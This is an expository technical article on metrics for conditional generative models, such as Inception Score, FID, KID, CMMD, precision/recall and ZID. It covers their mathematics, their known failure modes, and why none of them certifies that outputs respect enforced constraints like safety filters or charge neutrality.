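# Evaluation metrics for conditional generative models and whether they can certify enforced properties

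## What does a conditional generator promise, and what would certify it?

A conditional generator is a model that takes an input, called the condition, and returns a random output that should fit it, such as an image, a molecule, a robot's path or a passage of text. The model draws each output from a probability distribution, so the same condition entered twice can give two different outputs. Mathematically, the generator is a family of distributions P(x | c), one for every condition c, where x is an output. Each output is a list of numbers or symbols. For example, Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, writes a colour image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, which hold the red, green and blue values at each point.

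Researchers mostly judge image generators by two scores. The Inception Score (IS) is high when an image classifier is confident about each picture and its predictions vary across pictures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is low when generated pictures are statistically close to real ones. Neither score was originally designed to test whether a generator's outputs meet a condition. But developers often add a condition to keep something out, such as collisions from a robot's path or nudity from a picture, which raises the question of whether a good score shows that the outputs exclude it.

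A condition can be a class label, a text prompt or a constraint. Class labels give a finite family of distributions. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, so a generator for it amounts to 1,000 distributions. Text prompts give a distribution for every string a user can type, which is too many to list. A constraint is a rule that the output must satisfy. *AMGenC* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing glasses that takes a list of desired physical properties as input and also requires the electric charges of the atoms in each output to add up to zero. Sometimes developers impose a constraint during sampling instead of giving it to the model as an input. The constraint still determines which distribution the outputs come from, so the same definition covers it.

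### How guidance steers a diffusion model

Diffusion models dominate the generation of images and other continuous data. Such a model starts from random noise and removes the noise in many small steps, 50 in some set-ups and 4,000 in others. At each step a neural network estimates the direction in which the noisy image should move to become more probable. Guidance adds a second push, towards the condition. By Bayes' rule,

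∇ log p(x | c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c | x),

where x is now the half-finished image and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) labels the two terms on the right the unconditional direction and the guidance direction. In classifier guidance, developers train a classifier on noisy images and follow the slope of its confidence that the image fits c. Classifier-free guidance, the more common method, obtains the same direction by subtracting the generator's prediction without the condition from its prediction with it. A number called the guidance scale multiplies the push, and users normally set it higher than the formula calls for.

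*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) treats a constraint as a yes-or-no check on the finished output and defines h as the probability that the current noisy state will end in an output that passes. With the exact h, an exact network and the right starting noise, following the slope of log h would produce the real data distribution restricted to passing outputs. In practice, the sampler has an estimate of h, an imperfect network and a finite number of steps, and the method never runs the check on the finished output. A more accurate classifier does not necessarily help. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) gives a counterexample in which classifiers with small error guide the sampler badly. Guidance uses a function's slopes, which fine ripples can change a great deal while hardly changing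 its values.

Guidance improves an average, but not necessarily every image. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) proved that classifier-free guidance lowers the mean of 1/p(c | x), the reciprocal of the probability that a classifier gives to the requested class. They then ran 20 trials for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories at every guidance strength. At each strength, at least one guided image got a lower classifier probability than its unguided counterpart. Stronger guidance also changes the distribution of outputs, in ways that Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe as still poorly understood in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. In a simplified, exactly solvable case, they found that strong guidance exaggerates the features typical of the condition and pushes the outputs towards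 a single point.

Guidance can still produce large gains. Jaiswal and Farooque guided a molecule generator towards passing a filter on molecular weight and hydrogen bonding, and the share of molecules that passed rose from 54.3% to 96.8%. Stronger guidance raised it to 99.5%, but the share of distinct molecules fell to 63.2%, from 98.0% without guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, guidance towards greyscale pictures raised the pass rate from 7.2% to 60.0%. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) calls this kind of guidance a "probabilistic incentive", which seems about right.

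### Properties, checkers and violation rates

A property is a yes-or-no requirement on a single output. *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation* (Christopher, Cardei and colleagues, 2025) builds properties from smaller tests that each return 1 or 0, and an output must pass them all. The checker is the program, classifier or person that decides whether an output has the property. The violation rate under condition c, V(c), is the probability that an output drawn from P(x | c) lacks the property, and the satisfaction rate is 1 − V(c).

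Both rates depend on the whole sampling procedure, including its settings, so a violation rate measured at one setting does not carry over to another. Jaiswal and Farooque used a checker for images with many red pixels. With the same network, cutting the sampler from 1,000 steps to 100 raised the share of unguided images that passed from 31.5% to 46.0%.

Suppose a generator has two conditions, "safe" and "unsafe", and "safe" requires that a picture contain no nudity. When asked for "unsafe", the generator samples exactly from the distribution of real unsafe pictures. When asked for "safe", it samples from the distribution of real safe pictures 999 times in 1,000 and returns an unsafe picture once in 1,000. So V(safe) = 0.001, and a service that handles a million "safe" requests a day should expect about 1,000 violations a day.

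The generator's average violation rate depends on the mix of requests, because it weights each V(c) by the share of requests that carry condition c. If violations can occur only on "safe" requests, and half of all requests are "safe", the average is 0.0005. If one request in 100 is "safe", the same model's average is 0.00001. The worst-condition rate, the largest V(c) over all conditions, is 0.001 in both cases.

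A generator's average violation rate can be near zero even when its worst-condition rate is 100%. For example, a generator with 1,000 equally common prompts that always fails on one of them and never on the rest has an average violation rate of 0.1% and a worst-condition rate of 100%. An evaluator can test every condition when the conditions are class labels, but not when they are free text. A hostile user may also search for the prompts that fail; Christopher and colleagues mention prompts engineered to elicit harmful text. An average over ordinary requests is a poor estimate of that user's success rate.

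### Properties that a formula decides and properties that need a judge

Some properties can be checked with simple arithmetic. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) standardised the brightness of photographs in four image collections, so that a linear equation on the pixel values fixes each picture's total brightness. A program checks an output by adding up its pixel values and comparing the sum with the target. The paper reports the share of generated images that fail this check, alongside FID and IS. Checking charge neutrality is similar. Each element has a whole-number formal charge, and the charges of all the atoms must sum to zero. In silicon dioxide, for example, one silicon atom at +4 cancels two oxygen atoms at −2 each.

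Even here, the checker's result depends on the charges entered into the formula. Many elements can take more than one charge, so someone has to assign the charges before adding them. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, compared its own neutrality check with SMACT, an existing screening tool, on 5,000 structures from a materials database. The benchmark's check accepted 631 structures that SMACT rejected, presumably because the two assigned charges differently. Passing such a check also establishes only formal charge balance, and Lin and colleagues caution that this does not imply that a material is electronically neutral or that its local chemistry makes sense.

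No known formula can identify nudity from an image's pixels, so the checker has to be a trained classifier or a person, and both make mistakes. DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* that tests of whether an image respects its condition usually rely on a pretrained detector, which must cover the same concepts as the condition and may not exist. Jaiswal and Farooque used pixel formulas for redness and edge density, but they had to train a separate classifier to decide whether a generated digit was a 3.

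Checker errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose a million "safe" outputs from the example include 1,000 violations, and a classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures. It flags 900 + 9,990 = 10,890 pictures, so the measured violation rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. With a classifier that raises no false alarms but misses half the violations, the measured rate would be 0.05%, half the true rate. A larger sample would not fix either error. Harmfulness is even harder to check, since careful people disagree about whether a given text is harmful, and there may be no settled answer to compare the checker's output against.

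### Three claims and the evidence for each

"The model follows its conditions" can mean that its outputs resemble the right reference data, that they usually obey the condition, or that violations are bounded or impossible. Published results sometimes support each of these claims, but the evidence differs from claim to claim.

Resemblance needs a reference set of real examples and a way to compare two collections. Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, so evaluators first pass every image through a feature extractor, a pretrained network f that turns it into a vector of numbers, its features. Two summaries then describe a collection of N images. The mean μ is the average feature vector, and the covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how far each pair of features varies together:

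μ = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ),  Σ̂ = (1/(N−1)) Σ (f(xᵢ) − μ)(f(xᵢ) − μ)ᵀ.

DeVries and colleagues separate three qualities of a conditional generator: how good the images look, how much they vary under one condition, and whether they match the condition. They say FID and IS both fail to measure the third. FID uses only the mean, variances and covariances of the image features. For two images with features (1, 0) and (3, 4), the mean is (2, 2), the variances are 2 and 8, and the covariance is 4.

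Theory also has distances between whole distributions, and *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) uses two of them. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. For example, the event "contains nudity" has probability 0 among real safe pictures and 0.001 among the pictures the example generator returns for "safe". No event differs by more, so the distance is 0.001. Because a violation is an event, the violation rate is at most the total variation distance from violation-free data.

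The Wasserstein distance is the minimum average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If every reference image has brightness exactly 100, and a generator produces 100 in 999 of 1,000 cases and 110 in the other, then a thousandth of the probability must move 10 units, so the distance is 0.01. The 2-Wasserstein distance, which Guo and colleagues use, instead takes the root of the mean squared distance, giving √(0.001 × 10²) ≈ 0.32 for this generator. A generator whose images all have brightness 100.01 also has an average distance of 0.01, yet it violates "brightness equals 100" in every image.

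To show that outputs usually satisfy their conditions, an evaluator needs a checker, a stated distribution of conditions and a count of the outputs that pass, but no reference set. *CrystalGRW* (2025) reports such a count for a crystal generator. Of 10,000 structures, all kept their atoms at least 0.5 ångströms apart and 90.74% were charge-neutral. According to Lin and colleagues, unbalanced charges usually rule out under 20% of crystal samples but often more than 90% of glass samples, because simulated glasses contain hundreds or thousands of atoms and so have far more chances for an error.

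A certificate requires more than a high pass rate. It is either a bound on the violation rate at a stated confidence, which an evaluator computes from independently drawn outputs, or a proof that no violation can occur. Both include the assumptions behind them. In the red-pixel check, Jaiswal and Farooque report 100.0% satisfaction over 3,000 guided images, but one failure in 3,000 would still round to 100.0%. Even with no failures, the true violation rate could be one in 10,000, which would be acceptable for many uses. A generator with that rate would produce 3,000 images without a failure about three times in four.

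Guo and colleagues define a hard constraint as one that must hold with probability one, so a generator that fails even rarely does not meet it. No finite number of successful samples can show that a generator meets it, so the evidence has to come from how the sampler works. For example, the last step of Lin and colleagues' method swaps elements until the charges sum to zero, whatever the network's output.

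## What does the Inception Score measure?

The Inception Score (IS) is computed from generated images alone, so it doesn't compare them with a reference set of real ones. It uses Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) describes a standard suite of scores for ImageNet generators, and IS is the only one of them that doesn't use real photographs.

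### From class predictions to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. The classifier gives each generated image x a probability for every class y, written p(y | x).
2. The evaluator averages these predictions over all N images. The result, p(y), is the overall mix of classes.
3. For each image, the evaluator computes the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of its prediction from the average, which is Σ p(y | x) ln[p(y | x)/p(y)], summed over the classes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
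4. The evaluator takes the mean of the N divergences and raises e to that power.

In one line,

IS = exp[(1/N) Σᵢ KL(p(y | xᵢ) ‖ p(y))].

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives half the images a 90% probability of being in one class and the other half a 90% probability of being in the other. The average prediction is 50–50, each image's divergence from it is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368, and the score is about 1.44. The score would be 2 if the classifier were certain about every image, and 1 if the generator returned the same picture every time.

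Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, prove that the logarithm of the score is the mutual information between the image X and its predicted class Y:

ln IS = I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), so IS = exp I(X; Y).

H stands for entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and ln K when K classes are equally likely. H(Y) is the entropy of the average prediction, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the predictions for single images. Confident predictions lower H(Y | X), and predictions that vary across images raise H(Y). Mutual information lies between 0 and ln K, so IS lies between 1 and K, where K is 1,000 for ImageNet. Very roughly, the score is the number of classes the generator covers. If a generator produces 500 classes equally often and the classifier gives each image's class a probability of 1, the score is 500.

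### The requested label never enters the formula

Suppose the generator has two conditions, "safe" and "unsafe", and the classifier always recognises both kinds of picture. If half the requests are "safe" and the generator obeys every request, half the predictions are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Their average is (½, ½), each prediction's KL divergence from that average is ln 2, and IS is 2, the maximum for two classes.

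If the generator instead returns an unsafe picture for every "safe" request and a safe picture for every "unsafe" request, the violation rate for "safe" is 100%. But half the predictions are still (1, 0) and half are still (0, 1), so IS is still 2. The formula uses the image and the predicted class, but not the class the user requested. An ImageNet generator could likewise swap its outputs for "lynx" and "ambulance" without changing its score. Benny, Galanti and colleagues (2020) point out this omission in *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* and split the score into between-class and within-class parts to account for the requested label.

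Rare violations also barely change the score. The earlier example generator, which returns an unsafe picture for one "safe" request in 1,000, scores 1.999999 when the two requests are equally common. If every request is "safe", the score ranks generators in the wrong order. A generator that always returns safe pictures produces only one class and scores 1, the worst possible score, while one that returns an unsafe picture half the time scores 2.

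All of this assumes a classifier that can tell safe pictures from unsafe ones. Inception-v3's classes are mostly kinds of animals and objects, with none for safe or unsafe pictures, so the ordinary score would not separate the two.

### The evidence for the score in 2016

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Inception Score. In a GAN, or generative adversarial network, a generator learns by trying to fool a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. This training doesn't give researchers a single number for comparing two generators. Salimans and colleagues had been paying annotators to tell generated images from real ones, but the results depended on the set-up and the annotators' motivation, and changed drastically once annotators got feedback on their mistakes. An automatic score would avoid these problems.

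The researchers tested the score on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Annotators saw an even mix of real and generated images and correctly classified 78.7% as real or generated. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so high-scoring images were somewhat harder to tell from real ones. Real images got the highest scores, and generators that had collapsed onto a few outputs got low ones. The researchers also thought the score matched their own impressions of quality.

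This is decent evidence that the score tracked realism among the GANs of 2016. It isn't overwhelming, since guessing would give 50% accuracy and the researchers themselves could sort the original mix with over 95% accuracy. It also doesn't show whether the score tracks how well images match a requested condition, because the annotators judged only whether each image was real.

An ImageNet classifier was also poorly suited to CIFAR-10. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of Inception-v3's predictions, which could be at most about 10 bits. It was 1.97 bits for ImageNet photographs, 4.66 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 for images of random pixels. By this measure, CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. The ten most common predictions for them included "milk can" and "fox squirrel", although CIFAR-10 has neither class. *Activation Maximization Generative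 Adversarial Nets* (2017) argues that with an ImageNet classifier neither half of the score works as intended on such images, and that the score as a whole in effect measures diversity.

### Failures that a better classifier could fix

Some of the score's problems come from the network used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with two versions of Inception-v3 whose accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical, 77.2% and 77.7%. The scores were 9.74 and 10.85, a gap large enough to account for some claimed improvements of one generator over another. The score also depends on image size. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the generator BigGAN, gives a score of 166 for real ImageNet validation photographs at 128 × 128 pixels and 234 at 256 × 256.

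The classifier's categories also determine which differences between images count as variety. A generator of faces or bedrooms could produce widely varied images and gain little, because ImageNet's categories don't distinguish one face or bedroom from another. Barratt and Sharma recommend using the original score only for ImageNet generators and training a new classifier for any other collection. Researchers don't always follow this advice. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) applies IS to medical scans as an "exploratory" measure, but then treats one model's low score as proof that the model cannot produce high-quality output.

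The Inception Score fails most dramatically when someone optimises it directly. For each of the 1,000 classes in turn, Barratt and Sharma started from random pixels and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the classifier's probability for that class. The resulting images looked like noise but scored 986 out of a possible 1,000, when the best published scores were around 10. Starting from a GAN's outputs instead, they reached about 900 with images that looked no more natural than before. Salimans and colleagues had predicted this in 2016 and recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion.

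The score can also be lowered artificially. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) altered real ImageNet photographs with changes too small to see, chosen to make the classifier as uncertain as possible. The score fell from 250.74 to about 3.

A classifier that is harder to fool would probably help. The usual way to get one is adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it. Alfarra and colleagues used it to repair FID but did not try it on IS. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) hints at what would happen. Its method generates images by raising a class score, much as Barratt and Sharma did, but it uses an adversarially trained classifier, and the images look realistic instead of like noise. They beat BigGAN on IS but had a worse FID, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4, so a high IS still didn't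 mean a close match to real photographs.

### Failures that remain with a perfect classifier

An image affects the score only through its class prediction, so a thousand copies of one lynx image count as much as a thousand images of different lynxes that get the same prediction. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a generator that memorises one picture for each ImageNet class and gets a high score. A better classifier makes this problem worse, because the generator reaches the maximum score of 1,000 if the classifier is certain about each of the 1,000 pictures.

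With the actual Inception network, copying training images has a further advantage. BigGAN's developers found that real 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs score 377 if they come from the training set and 234 if they come from the validation set. The network learned from the training photographs and is more confident about them, so a generator that copies them scores higher than new real photographs would.

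Barratt and Sharma also give an example that uses numbers instead of images, with the best possible classifier. The real data come from two equally common classes, whose values follow bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The curves overlap, so even this classifier gives both classes similar probabilities for numbers near zero. A generator maximises the score by outputting enormous negative and enormous positive numbers in equal shares. That gives a score of 2, although the real data contain almost no such numbers. Even a generator that picks numbers uniformly between −100 and 100 scores higher than one that reproduces the real data exactly.

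Something similar seems to happen with guidance. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) reports results for guidance strengths from 0 to 4, with 50,000 images at each. Over most of that range, IS rose as guidance got stronger, while the images became less varied. The exaggerated features that Pfrommer and colleagues found under strong guidance would make a class easier to recognise and so raise the score, and losing variety within a class does not lower it.

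The Inception Score would have sampling error even with a perfect classifier. The evaluator compares the prediction for each image with an average computed from the same finite set of images, which makes the divergences slightly too small. Chong and Forsyth (2020), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the size of this bias depends on the generator. One generator can therefore score higher than another just because its bias is smaller, even if the evaluator uses the same number of images for both.

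### How researchers use the score now

Papers on ImageNet generators in 2026 still report IS, usually alongside FID. The two metrics can rank generators differently. *Advanced Pixel Diffusion Model with Guided Sparse Global Refinement* (2026) reports an FID of 1.60 and an IS of 317.9 for its generator at 512 × 512 pixels, while a competing generator has a slightly worse FID of 1.69 but a better IS of 332.6. In *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026), two generators have the same IS but FIDs of 6.81 and 7.27.

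Barratt and Sharma suggested in 2018 that the Inception Score (IS) of real validation photographs was in some sense an upper bound on what a generator could achieve. Generators have since passed it without becoming more realistic than photographs, so a higher IS does not necessarily mean greater realism. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports IS "to facilitate comparison with prior work". Real validation photographs score 232.2, and all the generators in the paper's main comparison score higher, from 256.7 to 318.8. But when people compared pairs of images, they still chose real photographs more often than images from the best generator in the study.

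IS is not always the worse of the two scores, though. When Yang and colleagues retrained a generator to match real images in the features of a newer network, its IS rose from 254.6 to 399.4 while its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71. They judged that retraining with newer networks improved the structure of objects, so FID may have been the more misleading score.

*Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) uses the score for a new purpose, as one of several proxies for a low rate of hallucinations, meaning images outside the real data distribution. The reasoning is that such images make the classifier less confident. Many probably do, but the noise images that scored 986 were also far outside the real distribution.

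For text-to-image models, *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) replaces Inception-v3 with the image half of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and uses the resulting score to measure diversity. *iADD* (2026) describes a version of this calculation in which CLIP turns each picture into a vector of numbers, and the softmax function rescales the vector so that its entries are positive and add up to 1. The remaining steps are the same as before. The entries of a CLIP vector don't stand for classes, so the rescaled values aren't probabilities of anything in particular. The score may still work as a rough measure of how much the pictures differ, but it can't show whether they match their prompts, because the calculation never uses the prompts.

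## What does the Fréchet Inception Distance measure?

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is zero when the features of the generated images and the reference set have the same mean and covariance, and it grows as the means and covariances become more different. For ImageNet generators, evaluators usually compare 50,000 generated images with the training photographs.

### From features to a distance

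The calculation has three steps:

1. The evaluator runs every image through Inception-v3 and records the 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer, just before the network assigns a class.
2. The evaluator computes the mean vector and covariance matrix of these features: μ₁ and Σ₁ for the reference set, μ₂ and Σ₂ for the generated set.
3. The evaluator enters them into the formula

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

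The first term is the squared distance between the two means. In the second term, Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the exponent ½ denotes the matrix square root, which gives Σ₁Σ₂ when multiplied by itself. This term is zero when the covariance matrices are equal.

With a single feature, such as brightness, the covariance matrices reduce to the variances s₁² and s₂². The second term becomes s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂ = (s₁ − s₂)², so FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the means. If real images have a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and generated ones have a mean of 103 with a standard deviation of 6, FID is 9 + 16 = 25.

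With two or more features, the second term also depends on correlations. Suppose two features each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0 in real images and 0.6 in generated ones. FID is then 4 − 2(√1.6 + √0.4) ≈ 0.21.

The formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions (bell curves in many dimensions) with these means and covariances. FID effectively replaces each collection of features with a bell curve and measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. The name refers to Maurice Fréchet's 1957 work on distances between probability distributions. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) points out that it does not refer to his distance between curves.

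Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. FID's main advantage over the Inception Score was that it compared generated images with real ones. For example, a generator that memorises one picture per ImageNet class would have a poor FID, because its images would lack the variation found in real photographs of each class. According to Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, the 2017 paper also showed that FID responds correctly to blur and random pixel noise.

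Like the Inception Score, FID doesn't use the requested label, so it can't detect the swap of "safe" and "unsafe" outputs described earlier. Computing a separate FID for each class would expose this particular swap.

### Small samples inflate FID

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them raise FID on average. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs with each other. The true distance is zero, but FID was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. Multiplying each FID by the number of images per set gives almost the same result (48,600 and 49,750), so the error is very nearly inversely proportional to set size.

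In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this pattern holds generally when features follow a normal distribution. With d features, the systematic error can be as large as a constant times d²/n, whereas the random scatter is only around √(d/n) for large n. The number of images needed for a fixed accuracy therefore grows with d², which is about 4.2 million for Inception features. As with the Inception Score, the error differs between generators. The paper mentions a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

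Chong and Forsyth's remedy, FID∞, computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite one. In the simplest version, the evaluator splits the images into one third and two thirds, doubles the FID of the larger part and subtracts the FID of the smaller part. An error of the form a/n, where n is the number of images, is twice as large for the smaller part, so the subtraction cancels it. A similar extrapolation from Chen's two numbers for real photographs gives about 0.05, close to the correct value of zero.

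Chen and colleagues extend the idea to cancel smaller error terms as well. On ImageNet, one of their estimators was as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. They measured accuracy against corrected estimates from 300,000 images, because nobody knows the true FID of a real generator. Even with 300,000 images, the ordinary calculation sometimes gave noticeably higher values than the corrected ones.

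### Visual noise with a lower FID than photographs

FID depends only on means and covariances, and very different distributions can share both. A coin flip that gives −1 or +1 and the standard bell curve both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the FID between them is zero. Chen proves that every distribution whose features vary at all has an FID of zero to some different distribution.

Chen also exploited this by adjusting the pixels of 512 small images of random noise until their Inception mean and covariance were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 new photographs. When Chen repeated this on CIFAR-10, the adjusted noise scored 31.1 and photographs scored 76.0.

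The small sample strongly affects this result. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *MIND* that a covariance matrix estimated from no more images than features is rank-deficient, so it records no variation in some directions. With 512 images, it covers at most 511 of the 2,048 directions. Both sets of photographs came from ImageNet, so the 58.6 is essentially sampling error. Chen fitted the noise to one reference set, including its chance irregularities, which new photographs can't reproduce. The experiment therefore doesn't show that noise would beat photographs in a standard test with 50,000 images.

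More images don't remove the blind spot, though. Chen constructed artificial features that form two clusters but have the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 samples, the artificial features had an FID of 2.00, against 1.99 for real features. These features were lists of numbers, not pictures, and finding 50,000 noise images that produce them may be much harder.

Optimising FID directly works at the standard sample size. Yang and colleagues retrained existing generators to minimise FID and got it down to 0.72, while real validation photographs score 1.68. The images still show recognisable objects rather than noise, presumably because the generators already worked well before the retraining. A generator can therefore achieve a lower FID than real photographs even if its images don't pass for photographs.

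Researchers disagree about how much it matters that the features of real images don't follow a normal distribution. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three normality tests to the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes, and all three rejected normality overwhelmingly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, reply that the formula is also exact for a wider family, the elliptical distributions, so failing a normality test doesn't discredit FID. This is mathematically correct but probably doesn't help much in practice, because elliptical distributions are symmetric around one centre and the COCO features form several clusters.

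### Distances that use more than the mean and covariance

One response is to replace the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairs of images:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are the features of two random real images, y and y′ are those of two random generated images, E denotes an average, and k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are. If real and generated images have the same distribution, a real image and a generated image are as similar on average as two images from the same set, and the result is zero. Unlike FID, MMD has an estimator with no systematic error at any sample size.

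The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses a polynomial kernel of degree three on Inception features, so it is zero whenever two distributions have the same average for every product of up to three features. KID didn't detect Chen's noise images either, since it was practically zero for both them and the held-out photographs.

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which compares CLIP features using a Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). In principle, it is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical. In one test, the researchers moved four clusters apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0, while MMD rose from 0 to 244.9. CMMD also gave steady values with small sets of images, whereas FID needed more than 20,000. But even a CMMD of zero would show only that the distributions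 of CLIP features match, and images can differ in ways those features don't capture.

### Too varied or too uniform

FID rises when images are too varied and when they are too alike, so an evaluator can't tell from a high value which fault a generator has. Chen demonstrated this with classifier-free guidance on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model for ImageNet, using 500 images for each of six classes. Chen tested guidance scales of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and both FID and KID, when combined over the classes, were lowest at 2. At a scale of 1, many images didn't look like the real ones, and the images became less varied as the scale rose above 2.

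Precision and recall separate these two faults. In the common version, the evaluator draws a sphere around each real image's features that extends to one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around generated images. At a guidance scale of 1, average recall on DiT was 0.75, but precision was 0.4–0.65. At a scale of 8, precision was as high as 0.89, while recall fell as low as 0.025.

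Density and coverage are later refinements of the same idea. For each generated image, density counts the real images whose spheres contain it, so one stray real image with a huge sphere has less influence. Coverage is the share of real images whose spheres contain at least one generated image.

Chen's proposed metric, ZID, tests whether two sets of images differ and indicates how. It measures the similarity of pairs of images within the real set and within the generated set. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" several hundred times, repeating the measurement each time. If the sets have the same distribution, the true labels should give a result much like the shuffled ones. ZID also shows whether the generated images are more alike than the real ones (under-dispersed) or less alike (over-dispersed).

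On DiT, ZID classified all six classes as over-dispersed at a guidance scale of 1 and under-dispersed at 2, 4 and 8. SiT-XL/2, a related generator, gave the same pattern, except that one class had no clear direction at 2. FID was less consistent on SiT. It was worse at a guidance scale of 16 than with no guidance for five classes, but better for the sixth (107.2 against 125.8), even though ZID classified that class's images as under-dispersed. With 500 images per class, sampling error inflates all these FIDs.

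ZID gave Chen's noise images a score of 17.2, compared with 0.86 for held-out photographs. In tests with eight kinds of artificial change to real features, it was the only one of 13 methods that detected every kind at least 70% of the time. These results are promising, but Chen fitted the noise to score well on FID, not ZID, and chose the strength of each change after pilot runs. Testing for any difference at all is also a very strict standard. The ZID test found a difference in every comparison of the BigGAN and CIFAR-10 diffusion models with real images, so its rejections alone don't help much in choosing between generators.

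FID can also get worse as pictures match their prompts better. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes this happening when users raise the guidance scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures follow their prompts more closely and score higher on ImageReward, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, but FID against COCO photographs gets steadily worse. A developer who chose the guidance scale by FID would therefore get pictures that follow their prompts less closely.

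Lee and Kim found a similar conflict when they gave the sampler more steps, which raised FID even though ImageReward also rose. To find the cause, they split FID into a sum of contributions from separate directions in feature space. One direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject, accounted for 24% of FID at 50 steps and about two thirds of the increase between 15 and 50 steps. The generated pictures were simpler than COCO photographs and became more so with extra steps, which raised FID.

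### Sanity checks for fidelity and diversity metrics

In the position paper *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested precision, recall, density, coverage and eight related metrics on simple artificial distributions where the right answer is known. In one check, the real data have ten clusters and the generator drops nine of them. The study didn't include FID, KID or CMMD.

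Every metric failed at least 12 of the 30 pass-or-fail criteria in the published results. Density passed 18, and none of the other 11 metrics passed more than 13. All 12 detected a difference in means between two bell curves. But none gave consistent values as the sizes of both datasets grew past 1,000, and some were still changing at around 10,000.

Two of the checks that every metric failed are especially relevant to enforced properties. In the first, real and generated data differ completely in one dimension and are identical in many others. Most of the metrics use ordinary distances between points, in which the many identical dimensions obscure the one that differs. A violation that changes one important feature and leaves the rest of the picture alone could be obscured in the same way. The second check compares continuous numbers with the same numbers rounded to integers. Most metrics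 missed the difference only when the rounding was very fine, but this still matters because an exact constraint, such as a fixed total brightness, can fail by a very small amount.

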